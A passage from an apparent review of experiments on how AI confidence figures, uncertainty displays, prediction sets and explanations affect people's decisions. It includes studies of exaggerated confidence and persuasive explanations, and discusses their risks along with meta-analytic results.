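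They tested its effect with a card game and 703 online participants. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and stated how confident they were that it was red. The game then showed a simulated AI's probability of red, and the participant could revise their guess and their confidence. The AI was calibrated by design, because the average share of red cards across piles with the same AI probability equalled that probability.

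The researchers changed the alignment by choosing which cards people saw. One group saw a fair sample. In the misaligned group, the game showed extra black cards when the pile was redder than the AI's figure implied, and extra red cards when it was less red. This biased participants' own evidence against the correction the AI's figure needed. Another group saw samples with the opposite bias, which exaggerated the correction.

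Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez counted a final guess as correct if it named the more common colour in the pile. When the first guess was wrong by this measure, participants in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the misaligned group.

In the misaligned group, the AI disagreed with first guesses less often, so it had fewer chances to correct wrong ones. This probably explains part of the gap, and it has little to do with how people read confidence. The theory behind the experiment doesn't explain the gap. It sets an upper limit on how well a rational player can do at a given degree of alignment, and that limit hardly differed between the groups.

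A fourth group provides a fairer test because it saw cards chosen in the same way as the misaligned group's, and only the AI's figures changed. Using data from 302 further participants, the researchers recalculated the AI's probability separately for people with very low, low, high and very high confidence in red. The measure of misalignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and final guesses improved by about 2 percentage points. The evidence was strong for rounds where the first guess was right and weak for those where it was wrong.

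A gain of two points is small for the effort required. To realign its AI this way, a bank would have to ask officers for their own answer and confidence before every recommendation, and collect enough past decisions to recalculate the figures at each level. The researchers expect larger gains from more data and finer groupings, but they haven't shown this.

### Deliberately exaggerated confidence

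Some researchers have questioned whether calibration is the right goal. If people give good advice too little weight, overstating the AI's confidence might lead them to better decisions than reporting it accurately. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using four yes/no tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and estimating incomes.

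The researchers simulated the AI's advice by averaging the answers of earlier participants. The advice was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, depending on the task, while people alone were right on 64% to 73%. The advice was roughly calibrated, with an error of 7.4 points. Participants marked their answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their marker, which they did only about half the time.

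From these data, Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model that predicted whether a person would respond to the advice and how far they would move. They then used it to find the confidence display that should make final answers most accurate. With A for the AI's original confidence on the log-odds scale, the new display was

1/(1 + e^−(α|A| + β)).

The value of β sets the lowest confidence the display can show, which is 73% when β = 1. The function doesn't change which answer the AI recommends or how the cases rank by confidence, so the researchers altered calibration without changing discrimination.

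They recruited 50 new participants in the United States for each task and showed them either the original or the exaggerated figures. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When they repeated two of the tasks in Britain, final accuracy with the exaggerated figures was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 higher for cities. In the combined data, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

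Participants did better because they accepted more of the AI's advice, which was usually better than their own answers. In the researchers' simulations, exaggeration added 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate but only 0.7 when it was 75% accurate. With a less accurate AI, exaggeration could have no benefit or make results worse.

Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs is consistent with this. Their overconfident AI also persuaded people to accept more advice, but it was right only 70% of the time, and people's accuracy rose less than with calibrated figures. The two experiments used different tasks and different amounts of exaggeration, so the AI's accuracy may not fully explain the different results. Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggeration does the most damage when a wrong answer looks certain and the user can't tell that the confidence is unwarranted. This is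 a serious risk in medicine, where a single confident error may matter more than a small average gain.

Nizri and colleagues propose a milder distortion, based on prospect theory. According to this theory from behavioural economics, people treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. With the parameter the researchers used, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% like about 17%. They therefore made the displayed figures more extreme, so that people would perceive the calibrated probability.

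Nizri and colleagues tested this with 150 crowd workers who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity given a rain forecast, and 175 who decided whether to approve loans. Calibrating the AI's probabilities hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed them. Adding the correction made decisions follow the probabilities significantly more closely in both tasks, although people did not report more trust in the AI. But the researchers measured the correlation between decisions and the AI's probabilities, not the accuracy of the decisions. Following the probabilities more closely is an improvement only where people had been giving them too little weight.

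All these distortions depend on users not adjusting to them. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate but never showed them the correct answers, so they could not learn that a displayed 90% was often wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the AI can mislead its users and say their methods are not suitable for practical use. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback on its answers during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. But they lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as its confidence figures, and they rejected more of its right answers when it was overconfident. Their accuracy did not significantly improve.

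## Choosing a form for the uncertainty display

An interface can express the same uncertainty as a number, a word, a picture or a list of possible answers. Readers have to interpret each form differently, and some forms leave out information that others show. But none of them makes the AI's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Form | Example | What the user has to do |
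|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Refuse, 62% confident" | Weigh 62% against their own chance of being right |
| Verbal label | "Refuse, low confidence" | Guess which percentages the word covers |
| Interval | "11 to 17 nurses needed" | Read the width as uncertainty, separately from the values |
| Needle | A pointer on a gauge from "refuse" to "approve" | Judge how far the pointer is from the middle |
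| Dot plot | Dots along the same scale, each for one estimate of the probability | See where the dots cluster and how widely they spread |
| Prediction set | "Payslip or tax return" | Check each option, choose one, and treat a longer list as a sign of doubt |
| Highlighted words | A shaded drug name in a written answer | Decide whether doubt about the word affects the claim, then check the claim |

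A label hides differences within its range. If "low confidence" means anything below 70%, a loan officer can't tell an answer with a 52% chance of being right from one with a 68% chance. In an experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, people solving logic puzzles clearly acted on labels of high, medium and low confidence. But none of them saw percentages, so the experiment can't show whether labels or percentages work better.

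### Needles and dot plots

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, tested whether adding an uncertainty display to an AI's prediction improves people's decisions, and whether the display's form matters. Online participants read short descriptions of people and predicted their income bracket, their credit risk or whether they would pass a class. Each participant did one of these tasks, with 8 practice cases and 40 test cases, and saw the correct answer after every decision. The AI was right on about 88% of the income cases, 76% of the credit cases and 82% of the class cases.

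The researchers estimated the AI's uncertainty about a case by running the AI on 100 slightly altered copies of that case. If small changes to the details moved the AI's probability a lot, the range of probabilities was wide.

In the first experiment, 445 people saw no AI advice, the AI's prediction alone, or the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Those who saw the prediction alone were more accurate than those without AI, and those who also saw the uncertainty were more accurate still. This second gain was about a quarter the size of the first and was only just significant (p = 0.049). Participants who saw the uncertainty did not take significantly longer, and their confidence in their answers matched their accuracy better.

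Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the display were more accurate than the AI predictions they received, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw predictions alone. The display may have helped mainly by getting people to accept good advice more often. In the earlier income experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, showing confidence did not raise joint accuracy. With a p-value this close to the threshold, the two results may not conflict.

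Marusich and colleagues checked their uncertainty estimates against the true answers before showing them to participants, and they warn that using their method without such a check would be reckless. For each case they calculated the Brier score,

B = (1/n) Σ (y − pᵢ)²,

where y is 1 or 0 for the true answer, pᵢ is the AI's probability of a 1 for copy i, and n is 100. High scores went with wrong predictions. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, since a copy scores above 0.25 exactly when the AI leans towards the wrong answer. A user doesn't know the true answer, and the check doesn't establish how well the displayed uncertainty alone would separate right predictions from wrong ones.

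The second experiment tested four displays on 600 new participants. Each participant saw a needle or a dot plot, which showed either a single estimate or the whole distribution of estimates. When showing a distribution, the needle display gave only the range, while the dot plot also showed where the estimates clustered. Marusich and colleagues expected participants to do better with distributions than with single estimates, and better with dot plots than with needles. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either comparison (p = 0.60 and p = 0.69).

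This is fairly good evidence that the choice matters little for these tasks. Both comparisons had 300 people on each side, so they would probably have detected a difference as large as the display's whole benefit in the first experiment, but they could have missed a smaller one. The second experiment couldn't confirm that uncertainty displays help, because no group saw predictions alone.

### Decimal numbers and traffic lights

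*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared numbers with colours on a task with more than two answers. The 104 participants, about half of them students, played customer service agents for a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. They matched ten emails to eight prewritten replies. A simulated AI ranked the replies and marked them with either decimals such as 0.57 or traffic lights. Its top-ranked reply was wrong for two of the emails.

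Across all ten emails, participants who saw decimals replied correctly 92% of the time, compared with 91% for those who saw traffic lights. The groups differed significantly on three emails. The decimal group did better on two, with 51 of 53 people correct on each, against 41 and 43 of 51 in the traffic-light group. The traffic-light group did better on the third, with 45 of 51 correct against 35 of 53.

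On that email, the AI gave 0.57 to a wrong reply and 0.43 to the right one, but the traffic lights showed both as yellow. Markus and colleagues suggest that people who saw two yellow lights treated the replies as equally good matches and chose for themselves, whereas decimals always show one reply scoring higher. Hiding the difference helped here because the AI slightly favored the wrong reply, but it would do harm where the AI's slight preference was correct.

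There were so few wrong recommendations, all in a fixed order, that quirks of a single email could explain the result. Every participant saw some form of uncertainty display, so the experiment can't show whether either form was better than none.

### How to build a prediction set

When there are many possible answers, the AI can show a list that gets longer as its uncertainty grows. Conformal prediction builds such lists so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage. For example, a bank that uses AI to sort scanned documents into payslips, tax returns, bank statements and contracts might want lists that contain the right type at least 80% of the time.

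1. The bank takes nine documents whose type it knows and that the AI did not see in training. The AI's probabilities for their true types are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.
2. It subtracts each from 1 to get a score. The scores run from 0.05 to 0.90, and a high score means that the AI thought the true type unlikely.
3. It finds the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of documents and α is the error rate it will tolerate. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-lowest score is 0.70.
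4. For each new document, it lists every type with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

If the AI gives a new document an 85% chance of being a payslip, the list contains only "payslip". If it gives payslip 45%, tax return 38%, bank statement 12% and contract 5%, the list is "payslip or tax return". If no type reaches 30%, the list is empty in this simple version.

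The 80% is an average over many documents and many possible calibration samples, and it depends on new documents resembling those in the sample. It isn't guaranteed for any one document, or for long lists in particular. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may use too few calibration cases because the guarantee formally holds for a sample of any size. With only nine calibration documents, there is about a one-in-five chance that the bank's lists will contain the right type less than 70% of the time. With 1,000, the rate would nearly always be within three percentage points of 80%.

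Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that whether the lists improve decisions depends on people's goals and on how they choose from a list. Even a large sample doesn't settle the question. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) illustrates the extremes with simulated users. An expert who always recognises the right option is right whenever the list contains it, however long the list. If someone picks at random, each extra option makes them less likely to choose the right one when it is on the list. With three options and 90% coverage, the expert would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 30%.

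### How people use prediction sets

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared prediction sets with fixed lists of the AI's three most likely answers. They matched the two for coverage and gave a third group no advice. The 450 participants, 50 per group for each task, identified objects in briefly flashed photographs, emotions in online comments or types of names in sentences.

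People were significantly more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with sets, which averaged 2.5 options, and 55.4% with fixed lists. Another 50 people, given sets averaging 2.8 options, were right 56.9% of the time.

Sets helped most when they contained one answer, so part of their advantage over a fixed list is that they shrink to a single answer when the AI's confidence is high. The experiment doesn't test whether sets help more than the AI's top answer alone, because no group received only that answer. On the emotion task, the top answer was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more often than people with sets were. Participants couldn't simply pick the top answer from a longer set, because they saw neither the AI's probabilities nor its ranking.

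In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label photographs from a list of 1,000 categories. Participants had no advice, the AI's top answer with a confidence figure, its top ten answers or a prediction set. Each participant labelled 16 photographs, 12 of which the researchers had degraded with effects such as blur, snow or frost. Overall accuracy was 41% without advice, 63% with the top answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with prediction sets.

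These similar averages conceal large differences between kinds of photograph. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct labels.

| Photographs | Top answer | Ten answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, degraded | 90 | 86 | 80 |
| Hard, ordinary, sets averaging 8 options | 56 | 65 | 74 |
| Hard, degraded, sets averaging 30 options | 17 | 36 | 45 |
| Hard, degraded, sets averaging 91 options | 41 | 30 | 51 |

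On the easy degraded photographs, the AI's top answer was always right, so the extra options in a set only gave people more wrong answers to choose from. On the hard degraded ones, the top answer was almost never right, but the sets contained the right answer nine times out of ten, so a long list was more useful than a single wrong suggestion. Where the sets averaged 91 options, however, they didn't improve on the 52% that people got right without advice.

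Participants also did badly with long sets on hard ordinary photographs. They were right on 53% of those with sets of about 51 options, compared with 74% where sets averaged 8. The photographs differed, so the length of the list can't explain the whole gap. On the same photographs, though, people with long sets did slightly worse than people with the other displays. When people with sets mislabelled ordinary photographs, the right answer was in the list 60% of the time.

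The good coverage on degraded photographs was partly luck, because the guarantee applies only to images like those in the calibration sample. Zhang and colleagues report that coverage stayed near 80% in other samples degraded the same way. A different kind of change in the images could lower coverage further.

### Shaded bands on a staffing forecast

When a forecast is a quantity, designers usually show its uncertainty as a band around the most likely value. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested such bands with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their job. The prototype forecast care demand and staff absences for the next 30 days. One version showed only the most likely values. Another added a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the actual value 95% of the time, and a button explaining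 that a wider band meant more uncertainty. A third version also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out. The researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks.

Participants easily found the days when a shift plan needed changing. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly named ones, they averaged at least 0.94 with every version. They did far worse when asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, averaging between 0.28 and 0.50. Many could not read the band correctly even with an explanation available.

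Participants' confidence in their decisions averaged 5.0 out of 7 without the band and 3.9 with it. Adding the record of earlier forecasts brought it to 4.4, which was not significantly different from either figure. Lower confidence would be an improvement if participants had been overconfident, but the study found no significant link between confidence and performance. Because so many of them misread the bands, confusion may explain some of the drop in confidence.

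A study of 16 people could detect this drop because each person tried every version, which removes differences between people from the comparison. But it is too small to estimate how many shift planners would misread a band, or to rule out a moderate effect on performance. The version with past forecasts always came last, so practice may have affected its results. The researchers tested whether people could read the display but did not measure whether they drew up better schedules.

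### Marks and hedges in generated text

A language model's answer may contain several claims, some more certain than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing where the uncertainty lies helps. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions and were given prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

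Each of four groups had 48 people. One saw no uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. For the fourth, the interface shaded individual words in darker red the less probable the model had found them. (Researchers call these output, relation and token marks, a token being the word or piece of a word that a model generates at each step.)

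Shading doubtful words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right, but also from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the benefit and harm nearly cancel out. The persuasive loan explanation had the same problem. Shading a few words may make the rest look reliable, though the experiment didn't test this.

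The diagram didn't raise agreement, but it led people to check outside sources less often. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without marks, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without outside sources. Checking less would be sensible only if the scores were trustworthy, and these scores came from prompting the model to rate its own confidence.

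Accuracy was 66% without marks, 65% with word marks, 65% with the diagram and 62% with a single score, and the differences were not significant. With groups of 48, the experiment could have missed small gains or losses. It also can't isolate the effect of finer detail, because the displays differed in visual design and the word marks used a different method of estimating uncertainty. A word's probability is an especially indirect measure of whether a claim is true, because a model can split probability between two synonyms in a correct claim or assign high probability to every word of a false one.

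Hedged wording expresses uncertainty within the answer itself. Villavicencio and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

The position of the hedges matters at least as much. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recorded conversations in which a person told GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which puzzle piece to place. Participants took that person's role and decided whether to accept or challenge each move. Most could not see the board, so they had to judge from the AI's message.

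| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the AI reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

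The AI was right on 36% of these moves. At that rate, participants with the description alone would correctly accept or challenge a move about 56% of the time. Hedges on wrong moves would raise this to about 67%, but hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty would lower it to about 54%.

A working system can't reproduce the better result, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges. The AI's reported uncertainty had a discrimination of 0.5 on these moves, no better than chance. Poelitz and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a wider set of moves, and the three models' discrimination ranged from 0.55 to 0.66. Participants judged recordings, and their choices didn't affect the puzzle, so people may respond differently to hedges when working with the AI themselves.

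### Matching the form to the task

A percentage or a needle is a reasonable default for a yes/no decision. Either one shows the difference between a 55% answer and a 95% one, and Marusich and colleagues found no gain from more elaborate pictures. A prediction set is a poor fit because it can name one answer or both, and a list of both gives the user no advice.

When there are many possible answers, showing a set of them is most promising if the AI's top answer is often wrong and users can recognise the right one when they see it. If the top answer is usually right, showing it alone is safer. The results with photographs also suggest withholding sets above a certain length. Another option is to make people choose only from the set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which this tended to produce more accurate decisions than a free choice, provided the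 AI was well calibrated. However, it prevents people from choosing the right answer when the set omits it.

The nurse-scheduling study is a reason to test whether users can read an uncertainty band on a numerical forecast before relying on it. Its participants had no difficulty with the question they needed to answer, which was whether a shift required action. A display could address that question directly by giving the chance that a shift will be short of staff, such as 30%, though Rollwagen and colleagues did not try this.

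For free text, these experiments did not show that marks or the model's own hedges improve accuracy. Before adding either, a developer can test on answers with known errors whether they fall mostly on the wrong claims. Another option is to state precisely what the AI has done, which requires no uncertainty estimate. In the puzzle experiment, that description alone cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones almost unchanged.

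## Adding an explanation to the advice

Unlike a confidence figure, an explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer that users can compare with what they know about the case. Some of the main experiments tested what an explanation adds when users also see a confidence figure.

### Kinds of explanation

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments on three common kinds of explanation: feature attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals. Language models have made a fourth kind, written reasons, easy to produce. If the AI's answer to a loan application is "refuse", the four might look like this:

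| Kind | What the loan officer sees | What might make the officer suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Bars showing how far each detail pushed towards refusal | The longest bar belongs to a detail that should hardly matter, such as the postcode |
| Similar cases | Three earlier applicants with similar files, all of whom defaulted | Those applicants were self-employed, but this one has a permanent job |
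| Counterfactual | "With one missed payment instead of two, the answer would be 'approve'" | Such a small change shouldn't reverse the decision |
| Written reasons | "The applicant has heavy debts, so another loan is risky" | The file shows that the applicant has repaid those debts |

Many attribution methods change the input and measure how the output changes. If the AI puts the chance of default at 62%, and removing the missed payments from the file lowers it to 45%, a simple method would give the missed payments a bar of 17 points. For a picture, a program can cover one small square at a time and colour the squares that change the AI's score the most when covered. Both results describe how the AI's answer depends on the input, but the 17 points don't establish that the missed payments make this applicant more likely to default.

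An attribution can be local, covering a single decision, or global, averaging over many. A global attribution might show that payment history usually counts for more than age.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would reverse the AI's answer. Haag groups it with its logical opposite, the anchor, which lists details that determine the answer regardless of the other details, such as "debts above 60% of income".

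Written reasons can come from a person or a language model. A developer can ask a language model for more or less persuasive reasons without changing how likely the answer is to be right, so a convincing tone is poor evidence that the answer is correct.

### The hope that a poor explanation would expose a wrong answer

Designers hoped that users would be sceptical of an answer whose explanation made no sense. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar warning sign, an explanation that contradicts the answer. Such signs can improve decisions only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones, and if users notice them.

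In early experiments, people usually did better with explained advice than alone. Bansal and colleagues collected eight such results, including the experiment with deceptive hotel reviews, but in all eight the AI would have done better by itself. In one, people judging whether a meal was high in fat were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with explained advice, while the AI was right 75% of the time. In another, explained advice cut people's average error in estimating house prices from $331,000 to $232,000, but the AI's average error was $200,000.

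Explanations could have produced these improvements just by getting people to follow a more accurate AI more often, without exposing any wrong answers.

### When people and the AI are about equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Some crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for 50 book reviews, and others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The LSAT questions require logical reasoning but no specialist knowledge. The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers trained for each task. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions.

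Each condition of the main experiment had about 100 participants. One group for each task worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence from the start, either without an explanation or with one of these:

- A one-sided explanation highlighted the words that most supported the AI's answer.
- A two-sided explanation also highlighted, in another colour, the words that supported the opposite answer.
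- An adaptive explanation was one-sided when the AI's confidence was high and two-sided when it was low.

A standard attribution method chose the highlighted words. One researcher also picked highlights by hand for another adaptive version, to test whether better explanations would help more. For the LSAT, the researchers found no automatic method that gave reasonable explanations, so they used written ones of at most two sentences, some condensed from a test-preparation book and others their own.

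Participants learned the correct answer after every decision. Those judging reviews earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't achieve just by following the AI. The table gives the groups' average accuracy in per cent, as Schemmer and colleagues list it.

| Condition | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 82 | 87.5 | 58 |
| AI alone | 84 | 84 | 65 |
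| Answer and confidence | 89 | 90.5 | 69.5 |
| With one-sided explanation | 88 | 92 | 68.5 |
| With two-sided explanation | 87.5 | 91 | 68 |
| With adaptive explanation | 88 | 92 | 70 |
| With adaptive explanation, highlights picked by hand | 89.5 | 91 | – |

Every group that had the AI's help was, on average, more accurate than both the AI and the people who worked alone. But no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the AI's answer and confidence. The spread of individual scores suggests that the experiment could have missed a gain from one-sided explanations of up to about half a point on beer reviews and about three points on the other two tasks.

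The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and the LSAT, one-sided explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In a yes/no task, this means people accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw one-sided explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on this task on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing them. In a sample of participants who described how they used the AI, 30% of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored it, compared with 23% for beer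 reviews and 11% for LSAT questions.

Adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. In each set of reviews, the AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence cases and 24 of the 25 high-confidence ones. People who relied on their own judgment in the low-confidence cases would therefore have to be right more than 72% of the time to do better than if they had followed the AI.

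Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Of the sampled participants who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, 9% said they helped them skim the text, and only 5% said they used them to check the reasoning. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the hand-picked highlights found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, but the two groups were almost equally accurate.

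### Combining explanations with uncertainty

*Why not both?* (2025) included a prediction-only group, which the study of reviews and LSAT questions lacked. 112 crowd workers used census details to predict whether people earned more than $100,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of the cases. Participants gave their own answer and their confidence in it, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. They did this for 12 practice cases, with the correct answers shown afterwards, and then for 16 test cases.

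The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw only the AI's answer, and the second also saw its confidence. The third saw both, plus the percentages of high earners and of low earners that the AI identifies correctly. The fourth saw all of this plus feature attributions, both for the case at hand and averaged across cases.

Final accuracy was significantly above the AI's 75% in every group except the prediction-only one. But the two groups with the most information were more accurate than the others before they saw any advice, and neither improved significantly on its first answers. People could also join the explanation group only if they correctly answered at least two of three questions about the charts, which may have selected more careful participants. The final scores are therefore weak evidence about how much either aid adds to the AI's answer.

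Changes within each group are more informative. In three of the four groups, including the prediction-only one, people improved significantly on cases where they were unsure and the AI was confident. When both the person and the AI were confident, accuracy fell slightly, but the drop was significant only in the explanation group. The researchers suspect that explanations combined with high AI confidence made people rely on the AI somewhat too much.

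Participants also rated how much they relied on the AI for each case. In the group that saw its answer and confidence, these ratings were 19% higher when the AI was confident. In the two groups with more information, the ratings hardly varied with the AI's confidence. The researchers think confidence alone gave people too little basis for adjusting their reliance. The additional information may also have distracted people from a useful signal.

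The explanations did improve understanding of the AI. Participants who had seen them were better at identifying which details affected its predictions, which changes would reverse a prediction and what it would predict for a new person. The test also had two questions on whether a prediction was wrong, but the researchers don't mention these in their summary of the gains. The joint accuracy of person and AI depends most on spotting wrong predictions. Still, a bank that must give applicants a reason for a refusal may value better understanding even if its officers' decisions don't improve.

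### The pooled evidence

Since individual experiments differ in difficulty and in how widely participants' scores vary, meta-analyses put their results on a common scale by calculating a standardised difference:

(average score with the explanation − average score without it) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread within the groups. If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 is a gain of five points and one of 0.09 is a gain of just under one point. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with the explanation would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 52 or 53% of the time.

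Schemmer and colleagues pooled nine articles in 2022, and Haag pooled 27 in 2026. Both analyses included only experiments in which each participant worked under one condition, so practice with one display couldn't affect results with another.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice, Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
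| Explained advice against no advice, Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained against unexplained advice, Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Explained against unexplained advice, Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias, Haag | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The first two rows include the benefit of the AI's answer, while the other rows come closer to isolating what the explanation adds. More evidence has made the estimate more precise but has barely changed it.

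Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis counted confidence figures as a form of explanation, while Haag's counted some displays with a confidence figure as unexplained advice. Neither therefore gives a pure comparison between explanations and prediction-only advice. Haag's estimate of the difference may be slightly too low, since some explanations were compared with a stronger baseline than a prediction alone.

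Even 0.09 may be too high, because weaker studies reported larger benefits. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as an unclear method of assigning people to groups or the removal of participants afterwards. The average difference was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the interval includes zero, so explanations may add nothing on average. A test for selective publication of favourable results found no sign of it.

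An average can also conceal real differences between experiments. Some variation is expected because each experiment has a limited number of participants. Heterogeneity is variation beyond what chance would produce, and it suggests that the true effect of explanations differs from one setting to another. A common measure is

I² = (Q − df)/Q,

where Q is the observed variation between results, with more weight on precise ones, and df is the variation that chance alone would produce on average, equal to the number of results minus one. Haag had 68 comparisons between explained and unexplained advice, and Q was 133.5. That gives (133.5 − 67)/133.5, or about 50%, so roughly half of the variation reflects something other than chance.

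Results varied a lot across the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pooled. In one, people predicting reoffending were right 63.9% of the time with only the AI's answer and 60.0% when they also saw anchor rules. In another, explanations raised accuracy at judging the fat in meals from 68% to 74%. The largest gain, from 65% to 73%, came when people choosing insulin doses saw similar cases, but only 15 people had that display. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so a bank can't assume that its own result would be close to the average.

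Much of the variation in Haag's data came from the five most unusual comparisons. Removing them reduced I² from 50% to 15% and left the average effect at about 0.10, so most of the remaining experiments are consistent with a similar, small benefit.

Haag compared three kinds of explanation and found no significant difference between them (p = 0.49). The standardised difference was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the figure for attributions differed significantly from zero, which isn't enough to show that attributions work better than the other two. The intervals for similar cases and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the kind of explanation.

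### More persuasive language-model explanations

Language models can explain an answer in clear prose, which might be easier to use than bars or highlighted words but might also make wrong answers more convincing. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* by varying how persuasive the explanations were.

In one study, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted people's income bracket or whether a student would pass a class. It was right on roughly 72% to 76% of the income cases and 67% to 69% of the student cases. The researchers used three prompts, designed to produce a plain explanation, a brief one in a persuasive style, and an extremely persuasive one. Text analysis confirmed that the explanations differed in persuasiveness, but the most extreme ones also contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

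The 320 online participants each did one task and saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with one type of explanation. Each participant made 20 decisions and saw the correct answer after every one. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read them.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (p = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. They had also expected people to follow the AI more often with each increase in persuasiveness, but this did not happen. People followed the AI significantly more often with plain explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase with mildly persuasive explanations was less certain, and reliance seemed to level off or fall when the explanations became extreme. Participants may have found the strongest arguments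 unconvincing.

Following a fairly accurate AI more often should normally raise accuracy. In a yes/no task where the AI is right with probability q, the change in joint accuracy is

q × (rise in acceptance of right answers) − (1 − q) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers).

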